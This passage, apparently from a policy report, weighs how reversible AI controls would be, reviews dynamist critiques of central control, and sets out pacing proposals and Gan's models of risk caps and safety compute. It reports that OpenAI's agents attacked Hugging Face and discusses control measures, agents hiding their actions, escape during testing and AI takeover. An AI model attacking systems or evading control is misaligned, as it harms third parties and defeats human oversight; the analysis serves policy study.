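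These governments could change their minds because voters and legislators kept the power to change the law. But lifting a ban does not restore an industry. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, and reopening them would be slow and expensive. The United States had no national ban but had built few reactors for decades. Two new ones at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started operating in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. A long halt to AI could similarly scatter the people who know how to build it, though much of their knowledge could survive in published research and existing software.

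The closest parallel to ending a single AI project's monopoly is what happened after the Manhattan Project. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on nuclear materials and the plants that produced them. It allowed private companies to operate reactors under licence in 1954 and to own nuclear fuel in 1964. The government gave up much of a monopoly it had created for national security, but kept control of nuclear weapons and the secrets behind them. However, a government that could use AI to do the work of officials and police, which nuclear weapons cannot do, would depend less on public consent and so have less reason to give up its monopoly.

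Emergency powers are the most worrying precedent, because the people who hold them often decide whether the emergency is over. Northern Ireland's parliament passed the Special Powers Act in 1922, during severe violence, and limited it to one year. It renewed the act every year until 1928, then extended it for five years, and in 1933 made it permanent. The act remained law until 1973, and the legal historian Laura Donohue has traced how the government kept using its powers after the original violence had subsided.

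Expiry dates have also had mixed results in the United States. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress then passed a law under which each emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency during the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades. Congress could at first end an emergency by a simple majority in each house, but since a Supreme Court decision in 1983 it has in effect needed either the president's agreement or a two-thirds majority in each house.

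An expiry date worked better, though slowly, for a surveillance power in the Patriot Act of 2001, which the government used to collect records of Americans' phone calls. The power was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it several times, restricted it in 2015 after Edward Snowden revealed how the government was using it, and let it expire in 2020. Because the power had an expiry date, legislators had to vote again to keep it.

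In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew during each major crisis and shrank only partway back afterwards. Famous cases may give too gloomy an impression, since people remember the powers that lasted and forget the ones that ended. Britain, for example, abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952, seven years after the war. The historical record therefore cannot provide a figure for *r*, but it does show that governments often keep powers longer than they promised and give them up more readily when other people can force a decision.

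### Which controls would be easiest to end

The table ranks the main forms of control from easiest to hardest to end, assuming each has ordinary legal safeguards. Good or bad design could change the order.

| Form of control | How it could end | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing rules | Each waiting period runs out | The legislature keeps extending the periods |
| National licensing | The regulator approves a model, or the legislature repeals the law | Licensed companies defend rules that keep competitors out |
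| Worldwide halt by treaty | Members withdraw or agree to resume | The treaty has no end date, or conditions that nobody can meet |
| Single project | The government allows others to build advanced AI | The project's leaders have AI that nobody else can match |
| World government with its own forces | The government agrees to give up power | Nobody outside it can force it to |

The form of control that is easiest to end may not be the best, because it may not last long enough. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. If a major power could leave an AI treaty as quickly, the treaty would carry little risk of permanent control, but it could not guarantee a wait of several decades. In the terms of the worked example, *r* would be low and *u* might be high.

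An expiry date does most to prevent permanent control if the people who hold the power cannot renew it themselves. A legislature could also require a larger majority for each renewal, though this would make it easier for a minority to end a control that people still needed. With AI, the expiry date would have to apply to the hardware as well as the law. If the law expired but chips like those in Aguirre's proposal still needed permission to run, whoever granted that permission would keep much of the power.

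Publishing the conditions for lifting a restriction lets outsiders judge whether it is still justified. California's ban on nuclear plants had a clear condition, but residents could do little to ensure that anyone met it. A condition such as proof that superintelligence is safe might be even harder to meet. Legislators could reduce this problem by also setting a date when the restriction would end, regardless of research progress, unless they voted to continue it.

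Dividing the decision among several keyholders can reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose each of three independent keyholders has a 90 per cent chance of wanting to end a ban that is no longer needed, and a 5 per cent chance of wanting to end one that is still needed. For simplicity, a ban that stays when it should end counts as permanent. The table shows the value of waiting under these assumptions in the worked example, where deploying now is worth 8.

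| Who can end the ban | Chance that an unnecessary ban stays | Chance that a necessary ban ends | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 10% | 5% | 7.6 |
| Any one of three bodies | 0.1% | 14.3% | 7.6 |
| Any two of three bodies | 2.8% | 0.7% | 8.7 |
| All three bodies together | 27.1% | About 0.01% | 6.6 |

Waiting is better than deploying now only if the agreement of any two of the three bodies is enough to end the ban. Requiring all three to agree would almost never end a necessary ban, but it would leave an unnecessary one in place more than a quarter of the time. The advantage of the two-of-three rule also depends on the bodies deciding independently. If the same president could appoint and dismiss the members of all three, they might in practice decide as one, and waiting would again be worth only 7.6.

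## The case for protecting open-ended discovery

Critics of central control want to protect open-ended discovery, in which people need not get permission to begin an inquiry or know where it will lead. They argue that if many people can try their own ideas and criticise everyone else's, somebody is likely to notice an error that an authority has missed. This extends to society as a whole the case for requiring two of three independent keyholders to agree, which works better than trusting one body because each keyholder can catch another's mistakes.

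### Postrel's rules for a dynamic order

Virginia Postrel developed this outlook in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). A dynamist accepts that an unplanned future will be untidy and that many experiments will fail, while a stasist wants stability or control. Postrel divided stasists into reactionaries, who want to keep or restore a settled way of life, and technocrats, who accept change as long as experts direct it. The divide between dynamists and stasists cuts across party lines. In the trade disputes of the 1990s, free traders faced opponents on the right who feared for national sovereignty and on the left who feared for social justice.

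In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, applies the distinction to AI. She denies that people who work on AI safety are generally against technology or afraid of risk, saying that many of them love new technology and are happy to make long-odds bets. She thinks critics are reacting to the stasist character of some safety proposals, such as the push in 2023 to license the training of advanced models. Two workshops she helped run that August concluded that licensing was not feasible, at least at the time. She also criticises planning backwards from a single "theory of victory". Most of the theories she has heard involve one project building AGI, and leave for later the question of what should happen after it wins.

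Postrel did not oppose all rules. She thought that good ones would:

- let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge
- apply to simple, general units that people can combine in many ways
- allow commitments that are credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable
- protect criticism, competition and feedback
- provide a framework within which people can create more specific rules that compete with one another.

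Contract law comes close to this ideal. It enforces promises without listing everything that people may trade, and an industry can write its own standard terms. Under a licensing system, a developer would first have to persuade officials that an idea was safe enough to try. If the officials wrongly refused, nobody could reveal the mistake by trying the idea.

### Knowledge as a defence

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a society that stops creating knowledge has no defence against dangers it did not foresee. His first premise is that problems are unavoidable. People's knowledge always contains gaps and errors, and they cannot predict what they will need to know. In an interview with Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, he imagines someone forecasting energy supplies in 1900. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, so the forecaster could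 not have included nuclear power, let alone the later movement against it.

His second premise is that people can solve any problem with the right knowledge, unless the laws of physics forbid a solution. A society that stops creating knowledge can therefore handle only the problems it already knows how to solve. It may be stable for centuries, but eventually it will meet a plague, a drought or an enemy it cannot handle. Deutsch told Walker that nearly all past civilisations were static until nature or other people destroyed them, and that a little more knowledge, about hygiene or irrigation for instance, would have saved them. He called the tight controls that Bostrom describes "a recipe for civilisation to be destroyed".

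Deutsch thinks fundamental knowledge is especially valuable because it can protect people from dangers they don't yet know about. Someone who understands how cells work is better prepared for a new disease than someone who knows only the treatments for old ones. His view is a problem for proposals to allow specialised AI but forbid general systems, if general systems turn out to be much better at basic science.

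Deutsch also argues that precaution undermines itself. The strong precautionary principle advises people to avoid whatever they do not know to be safe, but they do not know that their present ignorance is safe either. As he points out in the book, ships that break no records also sink. His objection, unlike Sunstein's, would apply even to a precaution with no harmful side effects, because people would still be exposed to dangers they did not understand.

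The argument's weak point is that a problem may be soluble in principle and still destroy people before they solve it. Deutsch accepts this, and told Patel in *David Deutsch* that people could make enough wrong choices to destroy themselves. His argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent halt than against a short one. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019) that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. At that rate, a fifty-year halt would carry a natural extinction risk of less than 0.06 per cent. Engineered diseases and nuclear war could add much more, and Deutsch's case against a temporary halt depends mainly on such dangers.

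### Does each discovery make the next one safer?

Deutsch also disputes Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn. He thinks every white ball, or useful discovery, reduces the number of black ones by making people more resilient. He adds that a few people might want to destroy civilisation, but many more could work on countermeasures.

How much this helps depends on how much protection each discovery brings. Suppose the first ball has a 1 per cent chance of being black, and each white ball makes the next draw 2 per cent less dangerous than the last. There is then about a 61 per cent chance that nobody draws a black ball, however long people keep inventing. If each white ball reduces the danger by only 0.5 per cent, the chance falls to about 13 per cent. If white balls give no protection, someone will eventually draw a black one.

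Drawing the balls faster doesn't change these odds, only how soon the result comes. Deutsch's conclusion that people should invent faster therefore depends on some danger outside the urn, such as an asteroid or a natural plague, that they can escape only by inventing in time. Faster invention could even increase the danger if people need time to turn a discovery into a working defence.

Deutsch is open to delaying some research. When Patel asked him about gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, he replied that it might be reasonable to learn how to make laboratories more secure before doing the experiments, and in principle even to stop the experiments until then. But he was suspicious of making every laboratory stop until it met a single standard, because the stop might be unnecessary and the standard wrong. By the same reasoning, he could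 accept a delay in training a particular kind of AI until developers could contain it, but would probably object to a worldwide halt with one test for everybody.

### Trial without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a related case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed "trial without error", his name for the demand that nobody try anything new without first proving it harmless. People often discover harms only through trials, so the demand stops them from gathering the evidence it requires. It also fails to account for the dangers that the new thing might remove. In Wildavsky's example, a jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run than at rest, but regular running lowers the overall risk.

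He distinguished anticipation, which means preventing particular dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with whatever happens. He thought anticipation worked best when people could predict a danger and knew how to prevent it, and that they should otherwise rely mostly on resilience.

Suppose a country faces twenty possible disasters, all equally likely and equally bad, and exactly one of them will happen. It can afford either to prevent five of them or to build general defences that would halve the damage from whichever one happens. Prevention would remove a quarter of the expected harm, and general defences would remove half. If officials knew that five of the disasters accounted for 80 per cent of the risk, preventing those five would be better. Prevention would also be the only protection against a disaster so bad that half its damage would end civilisation.

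### A means to safety or a good in itself

Wildavsky defends discovery as a means to safety, as does Deutsch in most of his argument. Anyone who values discovery only for that reason should support stopping a line of research that makes people less safe on balance. Postrel also values discovery and play for their own sake, citing the inventiveness of beach volleyball. In her view, a perfectly safe world that never changed would still have lost something important. This is close to Bostrom's view that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe.

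People can agree that discovery is good in itself and still disagree about how much danger to accept for it. If humanity could go on discovering things for millions of years, a ten-year halt to one technology would take away very little of that good, while a permanent halt might take away most of it. People who value discovery for its own sake therefore have most reason to care about whether those in control can and will lift the halt (step 6).

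### Learning needs survivors

People can learn from a mistake only if some of them survive it. Deutsch told Patel that he did not think people had the technology to end civilisation. Even if they deliberately unleashed "hell all over the world", he said, there would be survivors, who would resolve never to do it again. His confidence depends on the limits of existing weapons, so it gives little reassurance about a superintelligence that could hunt down survivors.

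He also doesn't expect AI to be far beyond people because he thinks a person could understand anything a machine could, given enough time and memory, and that people could add the same hardware to their own minds. But a system that thought a thousand times faster could do a year's planning in under nine hours, so people might lose control in the meantime even if they could eventually catch up.

Deutsch also says that people have become safer throughout the history of civilisation, and that too much scientific knowledge has never destroyed a civilisation. But people can look back only on histories that they survived. If a hundred worlds each took a risk with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, about fifty would survive, and their historians would find no extinctions in their own past, just as they would if the risk had been tiny. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the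 anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper of that name.

Deutsch can partly answer this objection because he also considers groups that did not survive. He told Walker that our species is one of six, eight or perhaps more that could create explanations, and that all the others are extinct. These cases suggest that ignorance is dangerous, but they provide no evidence on whether advanced science is dangerous too, because none of the extinct species had any. People have had nuclear weapons for only about eighty years, and advanced AI for much less time, if at all.

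### When change outruns learning

Some writers share Postrel's distrust of planners but think she treats very different kinds of change alike. Building more houses, power stations and railways changes life in fairly predictable ways, but a general-purpose technology can change how people deal with one another. Cars, for example, changed courtship as well as transport, because they let young couples get away from watchful neighbours. On this view, faster change is not progress if it leads to a way of life people would not have chosen.

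Very fast change could also undermine Postrel's own rules. People need time to learn whether a commitment will last, and competing groups need time to write rules and compare the results. Alvin Toffler warned in *Future Shock* (1970) that change could come faster than people and institutions could absorb it. If the harmful effects of an AI system took three years to discover and companies replaced their systems every six months, they would have introduced six more by the time people understood the effects of the first.

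The same writers accept that central planning has often failed badly, and they want governments to remove many barriers to building houses and producing energy. They think society should make a deliberate, collective choice about whether to build AI smarter than people, but not about each new bridge. Postrel could answer that someone would still have to decide which inventions were more like superintelligence than like a bridge, and might decide wrongly.

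### Nielsen's wise optimism

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes considering whether to give up technical work because science gives small groups ever more power to do harm. Yet over the past four centuries, as individuals gained more power, violence fell and most people became much safer. One common explanation is that people also developed better institutions, stronger norms and more concern for one another. Nielsen treats safety as something a society can supply well or badly, and asks what makes the supply keep up with the growing power to do harm.

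He thinks markets will not supply every kind of safety, because some kinds are unprofitable and some depend on the whole of society rather than on a particular product. He therefore recommends "coceleration", meaning speeding up safety, broadly understood, together with technical capability. He calls people who deny the danger foolish optimists, and compares them to a cancer patient who stays positive and ignores the disease.

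Nielsen is less confident than Deutsch that there will always be a defence. Whether an invention is ruinous often depends on what people have already built, so the order of discoveries matters. A missile shield, for example, does more good if it exists before many countries have missiles. But he fears there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would defeat almost any defence. If there were a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, he thinks the only protection would probably be to suppress the research that led to it. He finds that example implausible, but thinks self-replicating machines that spread out of control are more realistic.

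He also identifies a problem for anyone who relies on open criticism. The most convincing evidence that a danger is real would be exact instructions for causing it, which responsible people will not publish. And if people can already describe a path to disaster, finding it did not take a superintelligence. Demanding a detailed public demonstration may therefore be unreasonable. But a government that could justify restrictions with secret evidence would be very hard to challenge.

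### Would discovery by AI alone count?

Toner thinks some safety policies threaten a dynamic future, but so do AI systems that take power, people who use AI to seize it, and the possibility that people will gradually give up control. She would therefore judge a safety policy partly by the kind of society it left behind. If governments prevented an AI takeover by concentrating power in a few hands, she would regard this as success only if society could return to decentralised experiment. She admits she has no complete solution. She does not accept Bostrom's urn as a reason for central control, because she suspects that many dangerous inventions are dark grey balls rather than black ones.

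She also argues that people's ability to shape their own lives is an essential part of dynamism. AI systems might go on inventing and trading after people had died or lost all influence, but Toner does not think that would count as dynamism. Deutsch might disagree about some cases. He told Patel that true AGI would be capable of every kind of thought that people are, including art, love and evil. If so, its discoveries would be those of new people, but that would not excuse a future in which they had killed or subjugated humans.

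Deutsch has long denied that existing AI creates knowledge in this way. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argued that the apparent creativity of AI programs came from their programmers. In September 2025 Altman asked him whether he would be persuaded by a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of uniting the two main theories of physics, and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that he probably would be.

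The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a difficult case for Deutsch's original claim. Nobody could have programmed the proof into Claude, because nobody had it. Lean's maintainers independently confirmed that the proof is valid, but their check covers only that result and doesn't show how much of the reasoning came from Claude and how much from Alpöge, who worked with it. Some answers in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts may be equally sound, but each needs a machine-checked proof or approval from outside mathematicians before it can count as evidence against Deutsch.

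The proof also falls short of Altman's test. The problem was already famous, so Claude did not have to find a question worth asking. And a proof too long for anyone to read may show that a statement is true without helping anyone understand why. Some evidence suggests that AI is still weak at open-ended work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. An August 2026 essay, listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, argues from these studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are too few to show how long this weakness will last.

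On balance, the results refute the claim that AI can contribute nothing new to knowledge, but not the claim that it lacks a scientist's full creativity. If Deutsch is right about existing systems, stopping their development would prevent fewer discoveries than his general argument suggests. If he is wrong, stopping it would prevent more, but the systems are probably more dangerous too.

The argument that discovery makes people safer depends heavily on whether they can check what AI discovers. Mathematicians can use a proof they have never read if they trust the program that checked it. But no such program can confirm that a new constitution will protect liberty, or that a new drug will have no harmful effects in thirty years. If people relied on AI for such judgements and could no longer follow its reasons, they would lose much of their ability to correct errors, which Deutsch and Postrel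 want to protect.

### Policies that leave development dispersed

Several policies would reduce the danger without putting one authority in charge. Toner recommends every policy in the table except the last, though she doesn't say what each would fail to fix.

| Policy | How it would help | What it could not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and protection for whistleblowers | Outsiders could learn what developers know and criticise their decisions | Harm that happens before anyone can act on a warning |
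| Outside audits | Developers could make promises that others were able to check | Harm from a danger that auditors don't know how to test for |
| Open models, with some delay at the frontier | Many people could study, adapt and test them | Misuse of weights that nobody can recall |
| Defensive technologies | People could keep inventing with better protection | Harm from an attack that no existing defence can stop |
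| Resilience | Society could absorb shocks and recover | A disaster that leaves nobody able to recover |

A defensive technology can also be misused. According to Deutsch, the astronomer Carl Sagan opposed developing ways to deflect asteroids because someone could use them to steer one towards Earth. Deutsch thinks this was a mistake and wants faster work on such defences. Whether to develop a particular defence depends on which is greater, the natural danger or the danger of misuse.

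Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most detailed programme of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but slow to spread. Electric generators were common for nearly forty years before they did much for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, which would leave time to notice problems and respond.

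One argument for protecting open-ended discovery is that the main defences against misuse should be where attackers act, rather than inside AI models. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft without restricting honest users. Similarly, governments can make biological attacks harder by controlling dangerous materials, whether the instructions came from a person or an AI.

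Narayanan and Kapoor call their general approach resilience. Many of the measures they propose would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and legal protection for safety researchers. But they acknowledge that encouraging competition, releasing open models and relying on several regulators could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend doing these things cautiously and being ready to change course. This is reasonable advice for competition policy, which a government can reverse, but it helps less with open models, because nobody can recall them after release.

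They also object to restrictions in principle. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They apply this to forecasts of AI catastrophe, since there are no similar past events or precise models from which to calculate the odds. But even without reliable odds, inaction is not neutral, because a government that allows dangerous AI also exposes people to a risk they may reasonably refuse.

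### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed in an earlier restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their critics were mostly worried about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was normal at all in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor report that he agreed with them about jobs but thought the dangers might justify extraordinary government action, including bans on releasing some products.

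*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) replies that the argument about slow adoption never applied to misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before causing harm. Safety from attackers depends on whether AI helps defenders more. The paper gives the example of automated tools that find security flaws far faster than people can. These tools have long been free to anyone, yet defenders have gained from them, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

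They also argued that limiting who has powerful AI would gain little time, since open models were only months behind the best closed ones. They saw no AI equivalent to enriched uranium, which gave controls on nuclear weapons a physical bottleneck. Aguirre would point to advanced chips, which are a real bottleneck for training the largest models but a much weaker one for using models that developers have already released.

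Yet Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that governments had invested too little in resilience. Building it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies much more easily. They warned that governments that failed to prepare might be forced into harsher, less effective measures. This weakens their case for relying on resilience now, because the necessary defences are not yet in place.

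They revised their views further after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that they had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing models. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and to invest more in control, meaning outside measures that limit what an AI system can do even if its aims are bad. They say known control methods would have prevented the attack.

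They still think events support their belief in gradual change. The agents misbehaved openly while they were far from able to cause serious harm, and they were bad at hiding what they had done. That is encouraging, but this evidence has the same flaw as the record of past survival, because it would not include an agent that had hidden its actions successfully.

Narayanan still expects economic change to take decades, as he told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026). *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical essay, replies that people like this view mainly because they want it to be true, and that superintelligence could bring enormous changes. Slow adoption would not protect people from a system that escaped during testing, before any customer had used it.

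### Harms that dispersal could make worse

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if everyone relies on the same AI model, one flaw can affect everyone. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Suppose each model has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. If everyone uses the same model, that is also the chance that everything fails together. If people use five models with independent flaws, the chance that all five fail is about one in three million.

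Dispersed development protects well against failures that stay local, but poorly against failures that any single developer could impose on everyone. If each of five models has an independent 5 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 23 per cent. When a flawed model harms only its own users, five models are still much safer than one, because the others can keep working while people repair the damage. But if a single flawed model could release a deadly pathogen or take control of the world, using five would raise the chance of disaster from 5 per cent to 23 per cent.

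It also offers limited protection against a seizure of power. Rival companies and independent auditors could expose a secret plot, and people with capable AI of their own might be able to resist. But if the plotters won, they could close the newspapers, dismiss the auditors and confiscate the computers, so transparency has to expose the plot while courts, soldiers and voters can still stop it.

Gradual disempowerment is an even harder problem for defenders of dynamism, because competition drives it. Postrel's rules would protect people's right to criticise the process and to try running a business with more human control. But that business would fail if customers preferred the cheaper products of firms run by AI, even if most people wished that all firms would move to more human control together.

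## Slowing development by limits on speed and risk

A business that increases human control may lose its customers unless its rivals do the same, and AI developers describe the same problem with safety. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by late July 2026 many developers thought progress might soon have to slow, but that any company slowing down alone would lose ground to its rivals. Pacing would slow every company by rule. Its supporters hope to gain time for safety research without a halt that might become permanent.

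### Asking for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress. They wrote that these tools do not yet exist (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

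The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", which is close to the reasoning behind quasi-option value. A critic of central control could object to tools for buying time, and to Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch", for the same reason.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended preparing for a slowdown without committing to one. It wants the United States to use its talks with China to agree on guidelines and develop ways of verifying any later limits. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by the institute's researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues, says the evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this would speed up AI development. If the effect were small,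 governments might never need to use the limits.

In September, Amodei argued that companies should start slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

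Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach people much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His case for waiting therefore depends on what people have already learned by building AI models.

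Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. In November he added five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

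### Four ways to set the pace

In August, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published more detailed rules for how a company divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable AI (capability research) and making AI safer (safety research). *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with the simplest rule and moving to more demanding ones as regulators become able to enforce them.

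| Rule | Example | What an inspector would check | How a company might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | That nobody is training or improving models | Prepare training data for use after the pause |
| Minimum shares | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips | Get customers to produce training data for it |
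| Older models for research | AI research uses only models trained at least nine months ago | Which models help with research | Describe capability research as exempt safety work |
| Cap on risk | Each company may run a 1% existential risk per month | The danger itself | Press the assessors for lower estimates |

Under the second rule, companies would have to publish their safety research, so that inspectors would not have to decide what counted as safety research. A company that used the share reserved for safety research to build more capable AI would pay for the work and give the results to its competitors. But a company that had to publish everything might keep its best models out of safety experiments to protect its secrets. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5 per cent and allow some exceptions.

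The third rule resembles Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days but is at least three times as long. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research have less reason to oppose such a rule, because it would do little harm if they are right. If they are wrong, the rule would slow progress most when progress was most dangerous.

The AI Futures Project considers a cap on risk the best rule if regulators can apply it competently. A company could meet the cap either by slowing down or by using safer methods. To illustrate, the group supposes that full-speed development would carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a cap could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, a 40 per cent risk works out at roughly 1 per cent per company per month.

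A monthly cap does not limit the total risk, however. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 42 per cent after 18 months and 60 per cent after 30. Slower development under such a cap is safer only if companies stay well below the cap much of the time. A law could prevent this by also limiting the total risk.

### Can a regulator limit both risk and delay?

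A regulator may also want to limit the delay, so that a rival country does not take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both to limit the delay and to cap the monthly hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe would occur, given that none has happened yet.

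Gan's model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering, a point the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder. It ends when AI surpasses top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months, with half the computing power going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Total computing power doubles every six months.

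Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which makes every later model safer. If *F* is the capability of the best model and *F*′ is how fast it is improving, the hazard is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × e^(−*S*).

The first term is the state hazard of having such a model, and the second is the step hazard of building a stronger one. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves both.

In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, so development can last at most 30 months. Gan then works out the least that safety research must achieve:

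1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, there would be about a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month.
2. Reducing the hazard 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. At its usual 5 per cent share of computing power, safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard each month. Giving it all the computing power makes it only about 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. One halving then takes 2.9 months.
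4. The 5.8 halvings therefore take about 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 available.
5. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or about 0.57, times as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

Even 0.57 would probably not be enough, because it leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore considers a policy he calls learn-then-replay. Companies use all their computing power for safety research for 12 months, then follow the original development path a year late. Their computing power has quadrupled by then, so an eighth of it can do the capability research that originally took half. If the rest goes to safety, the policy works as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

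At that minimum, the policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over five years, and would receive nothing for the first 30 months. Few companies could survive that without public money. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a gentler version would take 7.5 months of learning and reduce customers' loss to 4.1 per cent.

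The 75 per cent risk, the 18 months and the one-year lead are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and none of these figures is a forecast. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan infers it from the group's estimate that a cap could reduce the risk to 40 per cent, which he treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. He also assumes that companies obey the rules and that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts. If later systems could still escape control, the total risk would be higher than 8 per cent.

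Other forecasters think the risk is much lower. Gan cites one group's estimate of 25 per cent by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. He lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, so the required productivity does not change. If the full-speed risk were 25 per cent and the ceiling instead stayed at 0.0492, the minimum would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35 by the same arithmetic.

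The result depends even more on whether early safety research helps with later models. If that research loses half its value as capability rises, learn-then-replay works only when safety research is more productive than Gan assumes. Amodei's remark about bacteria suggests that the loss could be large when models change a lot.

### Whether to slow down early or late

The AI Futures Project most wants to slow the later stages of AI development, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. In Gan's scenario, if development runs at full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Yet he finds that an early pause does more good than a late one, because what people learn during it protects them through all the later stages.

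A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety research, reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. After about 16 months of development, an extra month at the usual rate of safety research would increase the total risk, because people would already be living with a dangerous model and there would be little development left for new knowledge to make safer.

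A later pause is better if advanced models make safety research much more productive and early findings lose much of their value. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best time to pause is just over nine months in. Pausing then leaves a risk of 27 per cent, only slightly below the 30 per cent left by pausing at the start.

Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and pause afterwards could still be right if safety research becomes far more productive at that point. Gan's calculations begin after AI has automated software engineering, so they do not show that governments should slow the development of today's models.

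### Who should give up the computing power?

A regulator could also give safety research more computing power without slowing development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models.

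The better source of computing power depends partly on what happens once the most capable model is finished. If companies can immediately use their research chips to serve customers, a delay deprives customers of a large increase in service. It is then better to take computing power from customers during development than from capability research. In Gan's baseline, this is true if customers would get more than 63.5 per cent of the computing power after completion. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

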